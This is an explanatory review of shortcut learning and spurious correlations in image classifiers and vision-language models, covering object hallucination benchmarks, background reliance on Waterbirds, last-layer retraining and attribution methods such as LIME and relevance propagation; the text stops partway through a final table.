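| Model | Object recognised, with cue | Object recognised, no cue | Absent object reported, with cue | Absent object reported, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
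| Llama 3.2 11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

The cue made false reports almost five times as common for Llama 3.2 and at least seven times as common for the other models. Even with the cue, the models correctly answered "no" to about 80% or more of the questions. These results are good evidence that the scene raises the error rate, but they also show that the scene alone is usually not enough to cause an error.

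Several things make the gaps look larger than they should. Taking the largest of many gaps favours cues whose gaps are large partly by chance, although Hosseini and colleagues report that their results clearly exceed a random baseline. A hydrant in a warehouse may also be harder to see for reasons other than the missing street, just as vultures in trees were harder for classifiers than vultures in the sky. A photograph full of cues is also more likely to contain an object that the annotators missed. The researchers dropped keyboards, dining tables and sports balls for this reason, but the errors that Neuhaus and Hein found in POPE's labels are almost as common as Qwen3.5's 6.8%. The problem may be worse with ImageNet, where a photograph normally has only one label, so a picture labelled as something else could easily show a bird at the feeder.

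### Photographs with the object taken out

Hosseini and colleagues also removed the object from photographs. In the open models, they deleted the image patches covering the object before the encoder processed them. The three models they tested this way on COCO still reported the object in 34.8% to 40.0% of photographs with the cue and 15.1% to 16.4% of photographs without the cue. The models reported it in at most 5.5% of entirely black images.

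This is closer to a test of whether the scene alone can produce the object, and the rates are much higher than in ordinary photographs without the object. But the missing patches leave a gap in the shape of the object, and its shadow or reflection may remain. Classifiers could do fairly well with only a black silhouette against the original background. The researchers attribute part of the increase to the unfamiliar input. The difference of about 20 points between photographs with and without the cue is therefore more informative than the 35% to 40%, although the removed objects may have differed between the two groups.

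They then looked for the source of the bias by training simple classifiers on the output of an image encoder, without a language model. On a dataset chosen for its strong background cues, these classifiers recognised objects about 6 percentage points less often when the cue was missing. Qwen2-VL's gap on the same dataset was 5.9 points. Such a gap can therefore arise without a language model, although the classifiers may have learned some of the bias from their own training photographs.

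Changing the prompt helped little. When Qwen2-VL was prompted to describe the image before answering, its false reports in scenes with the cue fell from 9.5% to 4.0%, but its recognition of real objects without the cue also fell, from 91.9% to 82.3%. Telling it to concentrate on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds raised false reports to 16.4%.

### From GPT-4o's mistakes to a benchmark

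These tests begin with a suspected link between objects, but *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) began with a model's mistakes. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and got 11,225 wrong. When asked which of these errors might come from spurious correlations, GPT-4o suggested 1,717, and people accepted 194 of them.

For each of the 194 cases, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading cue and ten without it. The correct answer was the same in all twenty. For example, if an umbrella had led the model to call a sunny day rainy, all twenty pictures would show sunny weather and ten would include an umbrella. Yang and colleagues kept a case if the cue lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points. That left 124 cases, each with the original photograph and ten generated pictures with the cue.

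| Model | Original photographs | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
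| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o's 15.3% means little, because the researchers chose the photographs from its errors. The other models' results are more informative. All of them did worse than guessing on the original photographs, so they must often have chosen the same wrong answers as GPT-4o. But questions that one strong model gets wrong are likely to be hard for others, whatever the reason. The ordinary questions are also different questions, so comparing scores on the two sets does not show how much the cue itself matters. Comparing the generated pictures with and without the cue would show this better, although ten pictures of each kind is a small sample, and some cases probably passed the 30-point threshold by luck.

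Only some of the cases concern objects inferred from scenes. Object co-occurrence accounts for 33.1% of the cases, as when a model says that someone walking with ski poles is skiing. In the largest group, at 37.1%, the most conspicuous thing in the picture drew attention away from the right one.

Yang and colleagues then trained two models on some of the cases and tested them on other cases with different cues. The table shows their accuracy on original photographs from the unseen cases and on ordinary questions.

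| Training data | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unseen cases | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary | Llama 3.2 11B, unseen cases | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Original photographs | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated pictures with the cue | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

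The researchers conclude that models can learn a general skill of ignoring misleading cues, and that some of their accuracy normally comes from shortcuts. But a model could instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer, because that answer was wrong in every training question with a cue. This new shortcut would also lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. The mixed training makes the shortcut less useful, and much of the gain remained, so it probably explains only part of the gain.

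### Unlearning the background

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries to remove the association directly, with a method called PURGE. Its most successful version sorts COCO photographs much as SpurLens does, into four groups:

| | Usual surroundings | Other surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | Testing only | Train towards "yes" |
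| Object absent | Train away from "yes" | Testing only |

Each of the two training groups supplies about 8,000 examples. In its simplest form, the training minimises:

L = −average over "object, other surroundings" of log P(yes) + λ × average over "surroundings, no object" of log P(yes)

The first term rewards "yes" when the object is there, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises "yes" when only the surroundings are. The best results came from a variant that mainly penalises answers whose probability is still high compared with their probability under the original model.

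Training on these two groups alone could teach a model to answer "no" whenever it sees an object's usual surroundings, because those surroundings never come with the answer "yes" in these groups. The untrained groups provide a check. A model that had learned this rule would fail on objects in their usual surroundings, so accuracy on the worst of the four groups would have collapsed, but it rose.

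| Model | All groups, before | All groups, after | Worst group, before | Worst group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.4% | 77.5% | 32.0% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.7% | 82.9% | 46.3% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.8% | 77.2% | 47.5% | 59.2% |

The researchers also tested pictures that showed the surroundings without the object. Before the training, a model they do not name in the table reported the object in 56.0% of unedited photographs and in 64.8% of pictures from which a program had erased it. After the training, the rates were 19.8% and 22.5%. Taken at face value, the rates before training would mean that the scene alone was usually enough for the model to report the object.

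The unlearning study's starting figures look too poor, however. In SpurLens, no model reported absent objects in more than 21.8% of COCO scenes with the cue. On the random version of POPE, the unlearning study reports 67.2% accuracy for LLaVA-1.6-7B, while Neuhaus and Hein measured about 92% for three models of the same family, also called LLaVA-NeXT. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fixing a problem with the prompt or the answer format.

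After the training, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" to 99.2% of POPE's 1,500 questions about objects labeled as present. This is one of the best results, but it is suspicious because about 140 of those objects are not in the photographs, according to Neuhaus and Hein's corrections. The model must therefore have reported more than 120 absent objects. It may have learned the habits of COCO's annotators, since its training labels, like POPE's, came from COCO.

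The measured harm is small. Of more than 6,200 answers that LLaVA-1.6-7B had got right on three benchmarks, only 44 became wrong, mostly ones about small, distant or partly hidden objects. All three benchmarks test hallucination or misleading cues, so they may miss harm to other abilities. Yang and colleagues' study used a broader set of ordinary questions, on which both models lost at least 14 points after training on pictures with the cue.

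### Larger models, newer models

Larger models do not consistently do better. For InternVL2.5, the F1 score on the corrected POPE labels rises from 91.1% at 8 billion parameters to 94.1% at 78 billion. But on the SpuriVerse pictures with a misleading cue, Llama 3.2 scored lower with 90 billion parameters than with 11 billion, even though the larger version was better at ordinary questions. The two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL scored about the same.

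The evidence on newer models is mixed too. Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026, reported absent objects in 6.8% of COCO scenes with the cue, half the rate of the older Qwen2-VL. On ImageNet it did worse than Qwen2-VL, at 18.8% compared with 12.1%. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models, because each model's score depends on a different set of cues. Among the models in SpuriVerse, o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, did best on the generated pictures but still got about half wrong.

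None of these tests includes a leading model of late 2026. The newest models tested are two small open ones, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and the newest proprietary models date from the first half of 2025. For models of this kind, there is strong evidence that familiar surroundings raise the rate of false reports, since the effect appears in several datasets and holds after POPE's labels are corrected. The evidence that a scene alone is usually enough to make a model report an absent object is weak, because the highest rates come from pictures with holes in them or from a study whose models did unusually badly before any training.

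## Why training favours the background, and whether the object is learned too

A model that reports fire hydrants more readily in street scenes has learned a link between streets and hydrants. Its training pictures also showed the hydrants themselves, which are the better clue, but training can still favour the surroundings, as a small invented example shows.

### Cows, camels and two weights

Suppose a classifier tells cows from camels using two numbers for each photograph. The object feature is 1 for a cow's body and −1 for a camel's, and it matches the animal in every photograph. The background feature is 3 for grass and −3 for sand. In 95% of the photographs cows stand on grass and camels on sand, and in the other 5% the backgrounds are swapped. The background alone gives the right answer 95% of the time, as grass did for sheep in the thousand photographs.

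The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

score = w_object × object + w_background × background

The model outputs "cow" if the score is positive and "camel" if it is negative. Let the label y be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, so that the output is correct when y × score is positive. The object feature times y is always 1, and the background feature times y is 3 in 95% of cases and −3 in the other 5%. So y × score is w_object + 3w_background for an ordinary photograph and w_object − 3w_background for a conflicting one, such as a cow on sand.

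Both weights start at zero. With two labels, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−y × score)), and its gradient at zero pushes the weights up by these amounts, before scaling by the step size:

object: ½ × 1 = 0.5

background: ½ × (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3) = 1.35

The push on the background weight is 2.7 times as strong as the push on the object weight. After one step of size 0.1, the object weight is 0.05 and the background weight is 0.135. Ordinary photographs now score 0.455 and are classified correctly, while conflicting ones score −0.355 and are misclassified.

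More training slowly corrects this. As the classifier learns to label the ordinary photographs correctly and confidently, their loss shrinks and they change the weights less, while the conflicting photographs continue to change them. The background weight rises to about 0.8 and then falls. The classifier first gets the conflicting photographs right after about 230 steps.

With unlimited training, the weights approach the direction of the maximum-margin solution, the smallest weights that make y × score at least 1 for every training photograph. With conflicting photographs in the data, both w_object + 3w_background and w_object − 3w_background must be at least 1. The smallest weights that satisfy this are (1, 0), so the classifier ignores the background. Without conflicting photographs, only the first condition applies, and the smallest weights are (0.1, 0.3). A cow on sand then scores 0.1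 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the classifier calls it a camel because the background outweighs the object. On a plain grey background, with a background feature of 0, the same cow scores 0.1 and the classifier correctly calls it a cow, which shows that it has learned to use the object too.

### Why the shortcut outlasts training

Even with conflicting photographs, the shortcut fades extremely slowly. The background weight settles near 0.49, and its share of the score shrinks only because the object weight keeps growing. At the same step size, the background takes more than 50 million steps to contribute a tenth as much as the object. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that in a wider class of such problems, the background's share falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. The decline takes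 longer when the correlation is stronger.

To test this on neural networks, they started with images in which an added cue was unrelated to the label. They then copied the images whose cue matched the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying changes how often the network sees each image but adds no new ones, so the maximum-margin solution stays the same. The networks trained with the copies still relied more on the cue.

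The example also makes the maximum-margin solution look safer than it is. All its cows have the same object value, so a single cow on sand is enough to rule out the shortcut, but real cows vary. Using images of handwritten digits, Nagarajan and colleagues found that a linear classifier needs larger weights to separate more images by the digit alone. It can therefore keep its weights small by using the background for most images and fitting the few exceptions separately.

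Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit only the exceptions by the object, divided by the size needed to fit all the images that way. For a background feature of 1 or −1, their theorem puts the background weight between two limits:

1 − 2√r ≤ w_background ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, the background weight is at least 0.6. Changing the background of an image that only just reached the required margin of 1 then lowers its result by at least 1.2, to −0.2 or less, so the classifier gets it wrong. If the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole set, r is 1 and the upper limit is zero.

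Both the example and the theorem concern linear classifiers that are given the object feature ready-made. A deep network has to build its features from pixels, and a feature for a cow's body may be much harder to build than one for a patch of green. A deep network can also memorise individual photographs, so getting the exceptions right in training doesn't mean it will get new exceptions right.

### Easy features and useful features

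Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied what happens when one feature is easier to use than another. They made pictures by placing a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to classify the picture, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. But networks trained on the combined pictures used only the digit, and swapping the photographs at random had almost no effect on their output.

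Simplicity bias is the preference of neural networks for simple features over complex ones. A feature is simpler if a classifier's boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes with it. A simple feature needs only one cut-off, while a complex one needs several because the classes alternate along a line. In one test, the simple feature predicted the class correctly 95% of the time, and each of many complex features did so every time. Networks could learn the complex features perfectly when the simple one was missing. When it was present, they relied on it alone and scored about 95% on new data, so the bias lowered accuracy even when the test data came from the same distribution as the training data.

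Such datasets contain an unusually sharp contrast between simple and complex features. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used pictures of coloured, textured shapes and measured which features could be decoded from a network's internal activations, meaning that a simple linear classifier could be trained to read them. When two features predicted the label equally well, networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Before training, the features could already be decoded in the same order. Older ImageNet networks showed the opposite preference between shape and texture, so the order must depend partly on the pictures.

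Hermann and Lampinen also trained a network on data in which an easy feature and a harder one both predicted the label. The easy feature could be computed as a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one required an XOR, which depends on how inputs combine, so no single input is informative. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched only 80% of the time.

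*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictiveness (how well it predicts the label) from its availability (how easily the network can extract it). In the cow example, the background is less predictive (95% against 100%) but more available, because its values are three times as large. In the paper's experiments, greater availability could outweigh lower predictiveness, and deeper networks and non-linear ones were more biased towards the shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that in a two-layer network, a simple cue that always accompanies the label eventually suppresses an XOR feature.

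These results explain why a network might use the background, but they conflict with later work on whether it also learns the object. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, training often made unused features harder to decode, and the XOR feature could be decoded reliably only when the network was using it.

### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study reliance on backgrounds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. About 95% of the 4,795 training pictures show the bird on its usual background. The smallest of the four combinations of bird and background, waterbirds on land, has only 56 pictures.

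That group makes up 1.2% of the training set, so getting 40% of its pictures wrong lowers average accuracy by only about half a point on a test with the same mixture. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the network handles worst. The table shows the results of ordinary training for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
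|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Trained to the end | 97.3% | 100% | 60.0% |

The early result looks like the first steps of the cow example. The network got nearly all the pictures in its worst group wrong, although guessing would get half of them right. By the end of training, it got every training picture right but still got 40% of new pictures in its worst group wrong. The linear example can't reproduce this gap because its conflicting photographs of cows are all alike, whereas a deep network can fit 56 particular birds by their individual details.

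The background may not be the only shortcut. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) identifies the large majority of landbirds in the training set as another, since a network does better in training by favouring the answer "landbird". Both shortcuts would make the network more likely to misclassify waterbirds on land.

Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to lower the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. With early stopping, this raised worst-group accuracy on new pictures to 86.0%, while average accuracy was 93.2%. But the method requires a background label for every training picture, and it retrains the whole network.

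### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tried a much smaller repair. They trained a network normally, then froze everything except the last layer, which turns the features into scores for the labels. They replaced that layer with a new one trained on validation pictures, with equal numbers from all four groups. In a balanced set, the background indicates the correct label in only half the pictures. In the cow example, the background's initial push would therefore be ½ × (0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 3) = 0.

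| | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Last layer retrained | 92.9% | 94.2% |

The new layer could only reweight features the network already computed, so information about the bird must have reached the last layer. The original weights had given the background too much influence. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the scores for a Waterbirds picture were approximately the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the cow example.

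They tested the same idea without retraining, by showing networks birds on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and its first column gives the percentage of training images in which the background matched the bird.

| Training pictures | Test with land and water | Test on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% match | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% match | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% match | 38.4% | 94.0% |
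| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any conflicting pictures was right about only 38.4% of its worst group, but it did almost as well as the others on grey. The weights (0.1, 0.3) gave the same pattern for the cow. The network in the last row, trained only on birds against grey, scored just 75.2% with land and water, although its training pictures could not have taught it a link between backgrounds and birds. It may have learned such a link from ImageNet, on which all four networks were pretrained, or the change from plain grey to scenery may cause errors by itself. A low worst-group score therefore does not prove that a network learned a shortcut from the Waterbirds pictures. The 38.4% is better evidence, because it is well below both guessing and the 75.2% from a network with the same pretraining.

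### Was the bird learned from these pictures?

The network was trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, before it was trained on Waterbirds, so it may have learned to recognise birds from ImageNet. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) confirms that a network's earlier training and design greatly affect the quality of its features. Specialised methods for protecting small groups made less difference, as ordinary training produced features that were about as useful.

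Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half was a digit, now treated as the shortcut, and the bottom half was another digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle. When the top digit always matched the label in training, the networks got every picture in the worst group wrong. A new last layer trained on balanced data could still classify the lower digits and the clothing well, but not the vehicles, which are much harder to recognise than a 0 or a 1. When the top digit matched only 99% or 95% of the time, a new last layer could classify the vehicles well too.

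This largely reconciles the two sets of results. A network can compute a feature without using it in its answers, but it may not learn a hard feature if an easy cue is perfectly reliable. Decoding a feature doesn't prove that the network learned it, since Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour and shape from untrained networks. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a further comparison to check that their networks had learned more than can be decoded from an untrained one.

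A feature's prominence inside a network is also a poor guide to whether the network computes it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained networks to report several features and found that some dominated the activations even after the networks had learned all of them. According to *Representation biases* (2025), training on the hard feature first narrows the gap in prominence. Earlier training on ImageNet may help in a similar way when it teaches a network about birds before the network is trained on images with misleading backgrounds.

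### How far the repair reaches

Retraining the last layer did much less for the texture preference of an ImageNet network. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained that layer on stylised pictures and raised the network's shape share from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such pictures gives 81.4%. Retraining the layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%. Some of the preference must therefore lie in the earlier layers, which this retraining does not change.

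In medical images, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that last-layer retraining can raise worst-group accuracy, but that the retrained models remain susceptible to spurious correlations (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*).

Balancing the four groups also doesn't address changes within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this by altering the pictures in the smallest groups. On coloured digits, the accuracy of last-layer retraining fell substantially. On Waterbirds, changing the mix of species in the smallest group lowered the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods.

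Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why retraining sometimes seemed to help even without balanced data. They first suspected that the new layer moves towards the maximum-margin solution, which might ignore the background. But the layer had still not converged to that solution after ten times the usual number of training steps, as the slow progress in the cow example would suggest. The margins also didn't predict well which groups the network would classify accurately.

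They then varied the balance between common and rare groups separately in the two stages of training. Retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when its pictures were better balanced than those used for the original network. Researchers had earlier succeeded on Waterbirds without deliberate balancing because they used its validation pictures, which are better balanced than its training pictures. With the same balance, retraining one layer and training a whole network gave similar worst-group accuracy. This supports the view that the earlier layers already contain the features needed, since a network with poor features should gain more from full retraining.

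However, Waterbirds is a rather weak basis for general claims. Hill and colleagues note that some of its labels are wrong, and their image tests still used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The unlearning experiments on vision-language models also used examples in which the object does not match its surroundings, but they do not show whether changing a single layer would be enough.

### When the background is evidence

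Using the background is sometimes justified. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that when the object is only a partial clue, the background can supply information that the object does not. They deliberately exclude this case from their theory by requiring the object to be a perfect clue, as it is in the cow example.

People use such information too. Someone who sees a pale dot on a distant pasture will probably take it for a sheep. Suppose a sheep is twice as likely as a rock to look like that dot, and sheep outnumber rocks four to one on such pastures. The odds of a sheep are:

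2 × 4 = 8 to 1, or 89%

On a mountain where rocks outnumber sheep fifty to one, the odds that the same dot is a sheep are 2 to 50, a probability of about 4%. An observer who ignored the place would give the same answer in both cases and be wrong more often. But a clear view of the animal should outweigh almost any background. If a closer look shows wool and legs, and these are 10,000 times as likely on a sheep as on a rock, the odds of a sheep on the mountain become 200 to 1.

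A network that stops using a useful background therefore makes more errors on pictures with the original mixture. On Waterbirds, retraining lowered average accuracy on that mixture from 98.1% to 94.2%, which means about three times as many errors. If the ordinary network scored 74.9% on both kinds of conflicting picture and the retrained one scored about 94% on everything, the ordinary network would be more accurate overall until conflicting pictures made up about a fifth of the total. Kirichenko and colleagues saw a smaller loss on ImageNet photographs when they retrained the last layer on a mixture of original pictures and pictures with random backgrounds. They attribute the loss to the background being relevant to the label.

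Relying on the background is correct when the object is unclear, the link between object and background will hold where people use the model, and the background's influence matches the strength of that link. It is a fault when the link changes or when the background outweighs an animal in plain view. It is also a fault when people are looking for the exceptions. A biologist searching for animals outside their usual habitat would have little use for a model that missed them, even if its average accuracy were high.

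A feature can also help predict the label without showing what the network is meant to detect. Kirichenko and colleagues cite networks that were meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals. If one hospital treats more pneumonia, its token does help predict the label. A network that relies on that token would fail at a hospital with different tokens, and even at the original hospital, a doctor would learn nothing from the token about the patient's lungs.

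## Finding a shortcut that nobody has named

Someone who suspects that a network relies on the metal token in an X-ray can cover the token and see whether the output changes. Testing for reliance on grass is almost as easy. An auditor who suspects that a classifier uses fields to find sheep can collect photographs of all four combinations of animal and background and count how often the classifier labels each combination "sheep".

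| | In a field | Indoors |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 96% | 30% |
| No sheep | 40% | 1% |

She can now measure the effect of the background with the animal held constant, and the effect of the animal with the background held constant:

background, with a sheep: 96 − 30 = 66 points

background, without a sheep: 40 − 1 = 39 points

animal, in a field: 96 − 40 = 56 points

animal, indoors: 30 − 1 = 29 points

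On average, the background changes the answer by 52.5 points and the animal by 42.5. Accuracy over all four groups is 71%. If she had tested only fields with sheep and rooms without them, she would have seen 96% and 1%, an accuracy of 97.5% with equal numbers of each. A classifier that used only the animal or only the field could produce the 96% and 1%.

In percentage points, the field raises the chance of "sheep" more when there is a sheep (from 30% to 96%) than when there isn't (from 1% to 40%). In odds, the two effects are similar. The field multiplies the odds of "sheep" by 56 when there is a sheep (from 3 to 7 to 24 to 1) and by 66 when there isn't (from 1 to 99 to 2 to 3). The sheep and the field therefore act almost independently, as they would in a classifier that adds up a score for each.

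The auditor should also be careful about ranking the two cues. The 10-point difference between their average effects comes entirely from the gap between empty fields (40%) and indoor sheep (30%). With 100 photographs in each group, that gap has a standard error of almost 7 points, so it could be due to chance. The 39-point effect of an empty field is far too large to be due to chance.

The groups also have to match in other ways, such as the size of the animal, so researchers edit the images to swap their backgrounds. But the main limit of the audit is that somebody has to think of the field as a possible shortcut before they can test for it.

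### Covering up parts of a picture

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME that doesn't require a suspected cue. A program divides a photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, and records the probability f that the classifier gives a chosen label for each copy. It then looks for a simple formula that gives roughly the same results:

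g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

Here zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is grey, and wᵢ is the weight of that patch. The program chooses the weights to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The factor π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, so the formula describes how the classifier behaves around this one photograph. The program uses only a few patches to keep the result readable, ten in the paper's example with photographs.

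Suppose a photograph has only two patches, a wolf and some snow. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 90% when both are visible, 80% when only the snow is visible, 10% when only the wolf is visible and 0% when neither is. The weights are then 0.8 for the snow and 0.1 for the wolf. This is much like the four-group audit, except that it uses one picture and hides parts of it with grey patches instead of using a new scene.

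LIME works with any classifier because it needs only the outputs, but it can't describe everything a classifier might use. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The sepia covers the whole picture, so individual patches can't explain the label. LIME's weighted sum can also fit the classifier badly if patches matter only in combination, though LIME can measure how badly. The grey patches may also cause errors, as the black and grey backgrounds did in earlier experiments.

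### Wolves in the snow

LIME's best-known demonstration used a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues had made bad on purpose. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. The classifier used features from an early layer of Inception, a Google network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the image, whatever the animal looked like.

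Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of them correct. The classifier had mislabeled a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three other people judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

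| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but 12 students had already thought of the snow without any explanation. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the change may come from having longer to think. The students also didn't judge a good classifier, so it is unknown whether the explanations would have made them distrust that one too.

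The same paper describes a text classifier that learned a shortcut nobody had planted. It sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94.0% accuracy on test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them about atheism. On a new collection of web pages about religion, its accuracy was only 57.3%. Removing many of these words before training raised accuracy on the web pages to 69.0% but lowered it on the original test to 88.6%. Words are easier to judge than patches of a photograph, because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism.

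### The tag on the horse photographs

LIME explains one answer at a time, and nobody can read an explanation for every photograph in a large dataset. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, therefore used a program to sort attribution maps into groups. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, he was responding to slight changes in the questioner's face and could not answer when he couldn't see the face. Researchers therefore often call shortcuts "Clever Hans" behaviour.

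The maps come from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the classifier's score for a label and works backwards through the layers, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a share of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. At the end, each pixel p has a share R_p, and the shares add up to the original score:

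Σ R_p = f(x)

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier, a Fisher vector model, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. Their average precision on horses was similar, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model. But the network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. The dataset had served as a benchmark for years without anyone noticing the problem.

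The researchers confirmed the finding by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the older model no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the same model labelled the picture as a horse. Removing the tag hardly affected the neural network's output.

People first noticed the tag by looking at individual maps. The sorting program then found it again in four steps. It calculated a map for each photograph, shrank the maps to the same size, linked each one to the maps most similar to it, and looked for groups with many links inside them and few between them. To estimate the number of groups, it used the matrix

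L = D − W

where W records which maps are linked and D how many links each map has. The number of eigenvalues of L that are exactly zero equals the number of completely separate groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the program looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump.

For the horse photographs, it found four groups. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the tag in the remaining two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones. The tag probably formed two groups because its position after resizing depends on the picture's shape. A cue that can appear anywhere, such as a logo on the side of a truck, might be spread over so many groups that nobody would notice it.

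The sorting also revealed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they checked maps from all 20 categories by hand. The neural network needed square pictures, so they had filled the empty space by repeating the border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes, this usually produced plain strips of blue, and the network had learned to use them. Changing how the space was filled strongly affected the network's output. Finding the strips is better evidence for the method than finding the horse tag, because the researchers did not know about the strips beforehand.

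### When the user doesn't know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations on networks whose shortcuts they had planted. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and in each case added a cue to the training images of one label only: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

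They then checked that each network had learned what they intended. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network had given other labels, added the cue, and measured how often the network switched to the cue's label. They treated a network as relying on the cue if it switched for more than 85% of the images, and as normal if it switched for less than 10% for every cue and label.

They tested four gradient-based attribution methods and compared each method's map with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. The similarity score is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows the results for images with a tag. The first number in each cell is for a network that relied on the tag, and the second is for a normal network.

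| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
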